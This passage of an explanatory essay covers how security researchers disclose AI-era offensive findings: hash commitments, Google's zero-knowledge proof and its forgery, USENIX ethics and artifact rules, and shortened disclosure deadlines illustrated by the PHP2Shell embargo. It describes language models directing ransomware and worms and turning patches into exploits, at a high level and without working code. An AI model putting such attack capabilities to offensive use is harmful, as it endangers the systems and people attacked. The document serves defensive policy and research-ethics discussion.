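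Readers can therefore reasonably believe that worms of this kind are possible. The specific success rates are less certain until someone outside the team runs the worm or gets similar results on the same network.

### Committing to a finding with a hash

Researchers can sometimes offer evidence now and the details later. One method is to publish a file's cryptographic hash first and the file itself later. The hash is a short string of letters and digits that a standard formula calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash.

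The method works as follows:

1. The researchers write a full report of the vulnerability and save it as a file.
2. They calculate the file's hash and publish it, keeping the file secret.
3. They send the report to the people who maintain the software and wait for a patch.
4. They publish the file.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches the one published earlier.

If the two hashes match, the researchers have not changed the report in the meantime. To cheat, they would have needed to prepare two different files with the same hash. For a good hash function that produces *n* bits, this takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. The hashes Anthropic printed in April 2026 are 224 bits long, so cheating would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

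A hash hides a file's contents less well if the file is short or predictable. If the file contains only the name of a program and the type of flaw, for example, somebody could hash every likely combination and look for a match. Researchers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and they can reveal the string with everything else.

Anthropic withheld details of vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found because more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of reports and exploits, including several for Linux. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

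Anthropic later set up a public ledger that lists a longer, 512-bit hash for each finding. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. The company adds details once it has told the maintainer about the finding, and adds more as the case proceeds.

Readers can't tell the hash of a working exploit from the hash of a blank page, so until the researchers release the file, the hash shows only that they have committed to something. Even after the release, it doesn't show that an AI model found the flaw or did so without help. Readers have to judge those claims from the file and any records released with it.

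Anthropic warns that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed a hash. Outsiders can be sure only that the hash existed by the time someone else first saved a copy. A researcher who wants to prove a date should therefore send the hash to an independent archive immediately.

A ledger also does not prove that the list is complete or that every entry is sound, so a hash in it is better understood as a claim that still needs confirmation. When the security company VulnCheck first examined Anthropic's ledger, it could not find the one numbered vulnerability Anthropic had named at the project's launch. About five months after the launch, VulnCheck counted 202 findings that maintainers had fixed and 245 that had been withdrawn.

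Researchers who demonstrate a capability also have no patch release to help them decide when to reveal the file. The Toronto team could still have printed hashes of its code and the model's name in the paper. Researchers who later got access could then confirm that they had the version the team used in its experiments. They would still have to run the code to learn whether it worked as described.

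### Proving a result with zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Google used one in March 2026 for research on how a future quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems.

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimated that such an attack would take a few minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about one-twentieth as many as in earlier estimates. Google discussed the work with the US government and withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations a quantum computer would run. Symbolic Software (2026) called the proof a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

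Google's proof relies on software that can show a program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two numbers. If the secret numbers are 2 and 3, the proof shows that the program ran and produced 5. A reader can check this without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

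In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit, and the program was a simulator. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped if any answer was wrong. It also checked that the numbers of qubits and operations stayed below stated limits. The proof therefore showed that Google had a circuit that passed the test within those limits.

Random testing can't rule out very rare mistakes. If a circuit gave the wrong answer for one input in 1,000, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be 0.999^9024, or about 1 in 8,300. If it gave the wrong answer for one input in 10,000, the chance would be about 41 percent. Such rare mistakes matter little here because the quantum attack can tolerate them, but they might matter for another kind of claim.

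The proof also covers only part of the estimate. The circuit performs one calculation that the full attack repeats. The estimates of how many physical qubits and minutes the attack would need depend on further assumptions about hardware, which readers must judge for themselves.

In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, an early April discussion on a mailing list of the US standards agency NIST, Ivezic (2026) suggested that Google's proof was arguably stronger than traditional peer review for this type of claim. About two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that seemed to beat Google's results, and Google's original checking software accepted it.

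The company had found two important mistakes in the simulator. One let a circuit perform resource-intensive operations without the simulator counting them, and the other allowed steps that a real quantum computer could not carry out. The forged circuit used almost six million of the resource-intensive operations, but the simulator counted none. The cryptography worked as intended and proved that the simulator had produced this result, but the result was false because the simulator was faulty.

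Google corrected the software, and Trail of Bits says the mistakes didn't affect Google's scientific claims. Still, a reader of such a proof has to trust the program that does the checking. Outsiders could find the mistakes only because Google had published that program with good instructions. A team that wants to keep an attack secret should therefore make the test as open as possible.

The Toronto results would be much harder to prove this way. A short program can check whether a quantum circuit gives the right answer, but the worm's results depend on a language model and 33 virtual machines running for a week. Proving every step would probably take far too much computation, and even a successful proof wouldn't show that the network was realistic. It would be more practical for another laboratory to watch a complete run, inspect the code and publish its own account.

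### The case for open release

Babbush and Neven summarise the argument of the full disclosure movement, which holds that researchers should publish vulnerabilities openly because people who know about a danger can protect themselves and because public knowledge pushes companies to fix their products. The second reason is weaker for capability demonstrations, which have no single vendor to put under pressure. The first still applies, and a defender may want the code to test whether a security product stops the attack.

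Trail of Bits also argues that the more detail researchers publish, the easier it is for others to improve on their work. The company accepts delaying publication while users install a patch, partly because the delay keeps unskilled attackers from exploiting the flaw immediately. But it argues that a zero-knowledge proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also rely on the technical details.

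Secrecy may not last long. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported in June that other researchers had needed only two months to match and improve the withheld circuits. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students published their own version of the full-size model in August, before OpenAI released the original in November.

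These cases show that a result can become public despite its authors' caution, but a delay may still be useful. Two months would matter more if defenders used the time to divide their networks and replace weak passwords than if they did nothing until they saw an attack. Rebuilding a withheld system usually takes skill, while ready-made code also helps people who could never have built it. The fact that experts will eventually reproduce a withheld system is therefore a better argument for publishing the method than for publishing a working worm.

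GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, mostly lets researchers decide what to release. In March 2021 it removed a PoC exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email servers while attackers were breaking into those servers. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub, and the site rewrote its rules that June. Under the new rules, GitHub explicitly allows people to post exploits and malware for research and assumes they mean well.

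GitHub forbids people to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may also restrict research code, usually by requiring visitors to log in and only as a last resort by removing it. Because the policy depends mainly on how people use the code, it would probably allow the Toronto team to post the worm, but it offers little help in deciding whether they should.

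## What conference ethics review asks

GitHub mostly lets researchers decide whether to publish attack code. The four leading academic security conferences ask them to explain that decision in writing, and can reject a paper if the explanation isn't good enough. These conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

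In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper for CCS 2026, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined how all four conferences handle ethics. They read 99 calls for papers, which set out conferences' rules for authors, and 37 review forms. They also interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. Two interviewees weren't worried about authors taking rejected papers elsewhere, because papers at lesser conferences have little impact and do little for a career. This gives the four conferences considerable power over academics, but none over a company that announces its findings on a blog.

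### Where the rules came from

Security researchers began to argue seriously about ethics around 2009, when some of them wanted to infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to study them. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Under these principles, researchers should let people decide whether to take part, weigh harms against benefits, treat people fairly, and respect the law and the public interest.

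The conferences took up these ideas slowly. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013, and the first call Hantke and colleagues found that mentioned the Menlo Report was S&P's in 2022. That report is still the usual reference, although the US Department of Homeland Security has marked it as archived without offering a replacement, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

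A scandal helped speed up the adoption of conference ethics review. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately sent flawed code changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without their consent, to see whether such changes could get through. S&P accepted the resulting paper, "Hypocrite Commits", for its 2021 conference, but the researchers withdrew it after a public outcry. Reviewers had told them to consult their university's institutional review board (IRB), which checks research on people. The board decided that the study did not fall into that category.

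Nine of the 20 interviewees cited this case when explaining why conferences had formalised ethics review, although one called it merely a catalyst. The case also showed that approval from a university board is weak evidence that a security project is ethical. These boards would probably have even less to say about ransomware that researchers test on their own virtual machines.

### How a paper passes through review

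S&P and USENIX Security set up the first research ethics committees (RECs) in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. Hantke and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem flags the paper on the review form.
2. One or two members of the REC read the paper and question the authors through the online submission system.
3. The REC makes a recommendation. It cannot reject the paper itself.
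4. The program chairs, who run the conference's selection of papers, decide.

CCS has no REC. Its track chairs, who each oversee one area of research, handle ethical concerns instead.

Chairs sometimes accept a controversial paper and attach a public statement about its ethics. In interviews, one chair saw the statement as a warning to others, while another senior researcher objected that authors often post a preprint (a version they put online themselves) without it.

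RECs normally see only papers that someone has flagged, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may overlook an ethical problem. One interviewee therefore suggested that RECs also check a random sample of papers. Conferences can also disagree, and another interviewee had seen one of the four reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

Reviewers also see a project only after the researchers have finished it. Several junior researchers wanted to consult an REC earlier, but senior members doubted that the committees had time. Two of them said that an early consultation service had closed because few authors used it. Late review is a serious weakness when the experiment itself can hurt people, as in the Linux study. It matters less for a worm on an isolated network, where most of the danger comes from release. A conference can still influence the release if it hasn't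 happened yet.

### What USENIX asked in 2026

USENIX's rules for its 2026 conference are the most useful to follow in detail, because ACM's template for CCS 2026 also refers authors to them. Every paper needed an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. Authors had to list everyone the research or its publication might affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves. They then had to describe the possible harms, what they had done to reduce them, and which harms remained.

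Finally, authors had to justify doing the research and publishing it as separate decisions. This is useful for capability demonstrations, because a team may have an excellent reason to test whether a language model can run a ransomware attack, but that reason doesn't settle whether anyone else should get the prompts. USENIX added that the right choice is sometimes "not to publish the research after it is complete". Reviewers will rarely see a team reach that conclusion, because such a team has no reason to submit a paper.

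Authors were advised not to choose a decision first and then look for an ethical argument to support it. They were also advised not to assume that a method is acceptable because an earlier paper used it, since the balance of harms and benefits can change as technology does. For example, AI attack code that got poor results with a 2024 model might work much better with a current one, so a team can't simply copy the reasoning behind an earlier release.

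The rules were much more specific about exploits than about capability demonstrations. Researchers who find a vulnerability should normally tell the people responsible for the software immediately, and the paper should name whom they told and what happened. If they haven't told them before submission and have no convincing reason for the delay, the conference may reject the paper. For research that can help both attackers and defenders, USENIX told authors to "think broadly" about good and bad effects, from choosing the project to publishing it, but gave no procedure or test for deciding when the bad effects are too great.

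The rules about how realistic an attack is had a similar gap. Papers on the security of machine learning had to say who the attacker is and how practical the attack would be. But USENIX classified papers by the problem they address, so it placed PentestGPT, a system that uses language models to test computers for weaknesses, under systems security. A paper on ransomware that uses a language model would probably also fall outside the machine-learning category. Its authors could still state plainly how practical the attack is, which would help journalists as well as reviewers.

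### Sharing code and withholding it

USENIX also wants outsiders to be able to check the results it publishes. It introduced an open science policy in 2025, and for 2026 it expected authors to share their artifacts when they submitted a paper. Authors also had to list everything a reader would need to evaluate the work in a second appendix, called "Open Science". IEEE S&P only encouraged authors to share artifacts that year.

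USENIX's artifact-sharing requirement conflicts directly with withholding attack code. Its *Ethics and open science policy*, a short notice for authors, says that failure to share artifacts publicly will lead to rejection, even after a paper has been accepted. USENIX's full 2026 call allowed exceptions, although the short notice mentions none. One was "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". Authors who relied on it had to explain why, and the published paper also had to include the explanation so that readers could judge it.

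The word "before" is hard to apply to capability demonstrations, because the defences may never be complete. A strict reviewer could conclude that the exception doesn't apply, while a lenient one could let the authors withhold the code forever.

The reviewers' interpretation mattered because they could overrule the authors. Under USENIX's 2026 artifact rules, authors who failed to convince the reviewers that material should be withheld had to share it or lose their place at the conference. In the rules, USENIX gave zero-day exploits, which target flaws unknown to the vendor, as an example of material that authors might have good reason to withhold, but did not mention capability demonstrations.

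Authors could not withhold all their files just because one was dangerous. USENIX recommended putting sensitive artifacts in an archive where authors approve each request for access, and publishing the rest. If authors restricted material that wasn't sensitive, the conference could withdraw its acceptance. Under these rules, the Toronto team could probably have withheld its worm but not its test network, which the team already plans to release.

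The artifact rules also offered an outside check, which the Toronto results still lack. Authors could ask a committee to test whether their artifacts worked and reproduced the paper's results, even if the public would never see the artifacts. At least two members would examine the material in confidence and keep no copy.

Sending a worm to volunteers creates new ways for it to leak. But USENIX counted access to special hardware as an artifact, so the team could perhaps let the committee run the worm on the university's machines.

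Mandatory sharing has made more material available. According to the tally *USENIX Security*, papers with available artifacts rose from 142 in 2024 to 394 in 2025. Papers whose results the committee reproduced rose only from 99 to 150, because that check remained optional. A public link therefore doesn't mean anyone has confirmed the result, and a withheld file could in principle receive closer scrutiny than a published one.

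For the 2027 conference, USENIX changed the exception so that authors may withhold artifacts because of "adversarial risk", with no mention of waiting for defences. They should still show the artifacts to reviewers if at all possible. This suits capability demonstrations better, because a team no longer has to claim that a fix is coming and reviewers can examine code that is withheld from the public.

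### Applying the rules to the NYU ransomware

The table uses the NYU ransomware project to show what the 2026 questions might have uncovered. It compares the answers that the team's published work and public statements support with the points a careful reviewer would still have needed to raise.

| Question | Answers the team could give | Points to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the project affect? | Attackers who might copy the idea, and their victims | Antivirus analysts who might find a copy, and defenders who might read about it |
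| What harm could it do? | Little during the tests, which used the team's own machines and prepared files | Wasted effort and false alarms if a copy got out without an explanation |
| How did the team reduce the harm? | It built no means of spreading or hiding, and it withheld scripts and records | The uploaded program contained its prompts and had no clear label |
| Why do the research? | To learn whether a model could direct every phase of an attack | Whether a less complete program would have answered the question |
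| Why publish it? | To warn defenders and suggest protections, such as decoy files | Which details defenders needed, and what the team would do if a copy leaked |

Raz and colleagues' assurance that they released no usable samples belongs in the third row. A reviewer who knew only the paper would have had little reason to doubt it. Testing it would have required asking whether any copy had left the laboratory and whether that copy would run if somebody connected it to another model.

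One rule in the USENIX guidelines comes close to covering the upload, though the guidelines did not mention VirusTotal. Under that rule, researchers who experiment on a live service without consent should consider the burden on the provider and its other users, including human effort. The NYU upload took up ESET analysts' time. A team that thought of VirusTotal as a live service involving other people, and not just as a testing tool, might have handled the upload differently.

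USENIX also said that researchers who discover only afterwards that their work caused harm should take responsibility for it, document it and explain what they have done to fix it or prevent it from happening again. Under that rule, a later version of the NYU paper should describe the upload, the confusion it caused and how another team could avoid the same mistake. But USENIX considered it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write advice on avoiding it.

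### What happens before review

Even with perfect questions, ethics review would probably have come too late. The first deadline for USENIX Security 2026 was 26 August 2025, the day ESET announced PromptLock. If the NYU team had submitted its paper that day, it would have received a final decision on 4 December. The upload came before the deadline, and ESET published its correction eight days after it.

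Conference review also doesn't stop authors from publishing before a decision. USENIX explicitly allowed them to post preprints, give talks and disclose vulnerabilities during review. Review takes months, and defenders shouldn't have to wait that long for a warning. But early publication means that an attack may already be public when a conference rejects the paper on ethical grounds.

Neither the 2026 nor the 2027 USENIX call mentions the risk that journalists or security companies will mistake a prototype for real malware. The calls do discuss publicity, but to keep reviewers from learning who wrote a paper. USENIX asks authors to avoid timing announcements in a way that seems intended to reveal their identity.

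Authors could have included misreporting in their analysis anyway, since the 2026 rules asked them to consider everyone whom publication might affect, but they would have had little help in thinking of it. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* specifically for the new USENIX requirement. Its main table lists 13 kinds of people and organisations, including adversaries, vulnerable groups and the broader public, but not journalists or the analysts who have to identify unexplained files. Davis and colleagues say that authors can extend the list, and these two would be sensible additions for anyone who builds working malware.

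Anonymous review may make such mistakes more likely. Authors have to remove their names, university and other identifying details from the artifacts they submit. If a copy of an anonymised attack program reached VirusTotal, an analyst would find the kind of file that confused ESET. Conferences could avoid this confusion without revealing the authors by asking them to mark every dangerous file as a research prototype under review, with the conference as the contact. The program chairs know who the authors are and could pass questions on to them.

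Much of the relevant research never goes through academic review. The USENIX rules don't cover announcements on a company's own website, such as ESET's, or talks at industry conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON, though the organisers could adopt similar rules. Kelechi Kalu, who co-wrote the stakeholder guide, argued in an interview for Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* that companies should do the same analysis and involve their communications staff early. Involving communications staff early is a good idea for universities too, because the press office often decides how the public first hears about a prototype.

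### Reflection or paperwork?

Before USENIX made ethics sections mandatory, authors rarely weighed harms against benefits in their papers, which is the kind of reasoning a capability demonstration needs. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers and examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, recording whether each discussed ethics and which Menlo principles it addressed. They found that the discussions of ethics concentrated on review board approval, the protection of human subjects and the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

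These subjects are easier to report, since an author can state that a board approved the study or that a vendor received a warning. A team with a working worm may have no human subjects and no vendor to warn, so its ethics section would mainly have to weigh harms against benefits. The result doesn't prove that authors never weighed them, because published ethics sections omit many of a team's internal discussions, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out. But a defender or reviewer can't examine reasoning that the authors don't publish.

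Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security rejected more than 20 percent of submissions in its first cycle with mandatory ethics sections, mainly because the sections were missing. These submissions were rejected for breaking submission rules, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the research was unethical.

*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' totals for the whole year. They rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (about 15 percent) for breaking the rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The year before, USENIX (2024) rejected 100 papers on such grounds, alongside 2,176 valid submissions, a share of about 4 percent. The open science rules, which began at the same time as the increase, may explain some of it.

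If those 245 papers made up more than 20 percent of the first cycle, the rate in the second cycle was at most about 9 percent. Authors evidently learned quickly to include the right sections, but the rates don't measure whether they also learned to think about ethics.

Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied phrases from other papers or used a language model to write the mandatory ethics section. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password requirements, which reduce security because they lead people to reuse passwords. One program chair said of the section that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Others complained that it made everybody do extra work because of a few bad papers.

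More than half of the interviewees, however, said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. A senior researcher expected the empty phrases to disappear as reviewers commented on them. The best argument for making the section mandatory is that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable" and so wouldn't write a voluntary one.

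The rules may also affect a project before anyone writes the paper. Paschal Amusuo, who co-wrote the stakeholder guide, told Help Net Security that he used to consider risks only at the end, and that the new rules push researchers to consider them during planning. At that stage, researchers building a malware prototype can still make the most useful decisions, such as leaving out the ability to hide or never uploading the program to a shared service.

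All of this evidence comes from what researchers say about themselves. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed, and that interviewees may have given answers that made them look good. They did not measure whether an ethics section changed what a team built or released. Ben Stock, a co-author, was also a program co-chair of USENIX Security 2026, so he had helped run the system the study assessed.

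The paper recommends keeping the section mandatory but giving authors a short checklist, based on the four parts of the USENIX analysis, to decide whether they need a full discussion. Several interviewees had suggested something similar, citing the one that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS uses. A checklist would save time for a mathematician whose work harms nobody, but for an AI-directed attack it would be useful only if answering "yes" led to a proper explanation.

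USENIX has gone in the other direction, and its July 2026 call for the 2027 conference only recommends an ethics appendix (USENIX, 2026). This is its third set of rules in three years. The 2025 rules required authors to discuss ethics but not to follow USENIX's guidelines precisely. The 2026 rules required them to provide the stakeholder analysis or justify another approach. Half of the interviewees in the Hantke study had already complained that conferences keep changing their guidelines.

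The conference still has an ethics committee, reviewers assess the ethics of every paper, and the chairs can reject one on ethical grounds. USENIX expects ordinary projects to need little ethical analysis and wants authors and reviewers to focus on research with new or substantial risks. Ransomware directed by a language model clearly carries such risks, but researchers can now submit a paper on it without an ethics appendix and may have to explain their decisions only if a reviewer notices a problem and asks.

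## What coordinated disclosure offers when there is no patch

USENIX could write detailed rules about vulnerabilities because coordinated vulnerability disclosure was already an established procedure it could build on. AI has strained that procedure, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all changed it or proposed changes in the autumn of 2026. Several of its steps are still useful for a capability demonstration, even when there is no fix.

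### From private report to exploit code

In its usual form, the procedure works like this:

1. A researcher privately tells the people who maintain the software.
2. The two sides agree on a date for going public, or the researcher sets a deadline.
3. The maintainers confirm the flaw and prepare a fix.
4. They release the fix and announce the flaw.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, sometimes after a further wait so that users can install the fix.
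6. Exploit code comes last, if at all, because it saves attackers the most work.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls the private report "a head start". If many companies ship the affected software, they often share that head start under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a common release date. If the information leaks, Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, considers the embargo broken and tells the public immediately.

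Supporters of full disclosure would publish everything at once. They argue that openness protects users and puts pressure on vendors, and that attackers may already know about the flaw. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that most users can do little until a fix exists, so early publication mainly helps attackers. Vendors and researchers also have reason to distrust each other's motives. Open Source Security (2026) points out that a vendor can delay a fix more easily if it rates the flaw as minor, while a researcher who wants prestige hopes to find critical flaws. A disclosure deadline is a compromise because it gives the vendor time to fix the flaw without letting it delay forever.

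### New deadlines for AI-found flaws

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized the best-known deadline, which is 90 days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that the security analyst Himanshu Anand argues the deadline rested on: the researcher is probably the only person who has found the flaw, anyone else will take a while to find it, the vendor therefore has a comfortable lead, and attackers need days or weeks after the patch comes out to work out an exploit from it. Anand thinks language models have undermined all four.

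Project Zero largely agrees. Its old rule gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then gave users up to 30 more to install the patch before the team published the details. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The 90-day period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

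Silvanovich gives three reasons for the new rule. Several people, including criminals, are now more likely to find the same flaw. Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that keeping the details quiet afterwards gives users a false sense of safety. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. The new rule avoids frequent arguments about whether a vendor has fixed a flaw.

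The details now appear on day 90 whether a vendor patches on day 10, which leaves 80 days before publication, or on day 89, which leaves one. The rule therefore rewards fast patching but no longer guarantees users any time to update.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter disclosure deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's main argument is also rediscovery, since a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It adds that maintainers should need less time because models can help write fixes.

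*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five stages of OpenAI's October 2026 proposal for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using advanced models to look for ways around it. Affected organisations then get time to prepare, governments join the response, and the maintainers bring in more companies. After the patch comes out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps users install it.

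| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch by the deadline | Publishes after 90 days, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | Publishes after 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others | Sets no number of days |
| Patch released early | Publishes on the same date as without a patch | Publishes full technical details 30 days after the patch (previously 45) | Publishes guidance after the patch |
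| Attackers already using the flaw | Follows Google's separate policy for such flaws | Allows 7 days | Reconsiders the timeline |
| Exploit code | No separate date | No separate date | Goes early to participants who need it for their work |

Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also waits after a patch before publishing details, which Project Zero considers pointless. Silvanovich concedes that assuming instant exploitation is an imperfect model of what attackers do, and the PHP case below suggests that waiting can still help when a flaw is hard to exploit.

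All three leave room for judgement. Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware flaws and says it will continue to. Anthropic will negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Its new limits don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. If a maintainer doesn't reply to a report, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

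### PHP2Shell

The largest recent test of an embargo involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, popularly called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, after an outside audit. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, every possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team decided by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

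On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was using an OpenAI model to audit PHP, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The fix then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff. The case strongly supports the rediscovery argument. It also strongly supports deadlines, because the team had known about the problem for about two years and treated it as urgent only after seeing proof that the attack worked.

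PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install. Volker Dusch, who handled the team's communication, told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the fix had to pass through several Linux distributors and the makers of ready-to-run server packages. The team also worked with companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, so they could block attacks on sites that had not updated yet.

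The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. The Tom's Hardware headline *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes the leak to somebody who did not know about the restrictions. The team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the software company Chainguard published its own corrected versions of PHP at 07:41 that morning.

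Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons for breaking the embargo, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). He said that the news was already leaking, that other security companies had reported attacks, and that the flaw was easy to find. By his account, one of the original researchers had told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and the company found the flaw that night with an AI model and a basic prompt. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the reports described attempts to exploit the flaw, not successful attacks. He also said that Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team. Lorenc says he told the group immediately.

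Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo and some were still preparing fixes. That criticism seems right about how Chainguard made its decision. An early patch also gives attackers something to study while most users are still waiting for theirs. But the leak made an early release reasonable to discuss. Red Hat's policy is to go public when an embargo breaks, and OpenAI's plan would have participants reconsider the date after a leak. That night, the PHP group apparently had no shared answer on who could end the embargo or whether a failed attack counted as exploitation.

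### Attempts, decoys and victims

Journalists and security companies also used the word "exploitation" for attempts that may not have succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October. The security company OffSeq announced that it had captured the first 48 hours of exploitation, starting about 16 hours before the patch. But OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) acknowledges that the company's decoy servers only record what attackers send and cannot be broken into. Their records are good evidence that people attempted attacks, but not that any attack worked.

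On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. The next day, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) explained why: most public exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, and a standard protection that shuffles the positions of data in a computer's memory defeated them. A researcher at VulnCheck called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional". Dusch had checked several exploits that people were showing off on social media and found they worked only on specially modified copies of PHP.

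Other decoys run the real, unpatched software, so an attacker can take them over. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys of this kind. Karimi had chosen settings to make the attack easier. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one address. Those figures don't give a success rate for ordinary servers, because attacks could succeed only on the GreyNoise decoys that were vulnerable.

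When a real attacker compromises a decoy, there is no victim, and the attack shows only that the exploit works on one configuration. Mass exploitation would require an exploit that works on many different servers whose owners have not made them easy to attack. Denis Calderone, the technology chief of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media UK that many attempts, a working exploit on a specific server and a mass-exploitation event are "three different things". At the time, Trail of Bits reportedly had an unreleased exploit that worked on normal server settings.

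Sophos retracted a report of successful exploitation, and Unit 42 retracted a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Even so, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) ran on 4 November under a headline saying that the exploit "ravages servers", which doesn't fit the October evidence. A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

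The alarm was disruptive. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Some of these shutdowns were probably sensible, since nobody could know yet how hard the flaws would be to exploit, and a day later more than 41 million PHP services on the internet still ran affected versions, while about one million ran a corrected one.

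The embargo leaked after 70 days, and the patch arrived on day 71, within Project Zero's current 90-day limit. Under a 60-day limit, the details would have been published 11 days before the patch, and under Anthropic's 30-day limit for serious flaws, 41 days before, unless Anthropic had made an exception. A shorter limit might have made the team work faster, but several people were already working on the fix full time, eventually through weekends, so it is hard to believe that they could have finished in 30 days.

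It is less certain how much the secrecy protected anyone. The preparation clearly helped some sites. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's filter began blocking the attack 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix, although CrowdSec is describing its own product. But PHP2Shell was unusually hard to exploit, and that alone could explain why there was no wave of break-ins in the first week.

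### Is the 90-day norm dead?

Anand bases the case for much shorter deadlines on three examples. In April 2026, Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. In the third example, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but others who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

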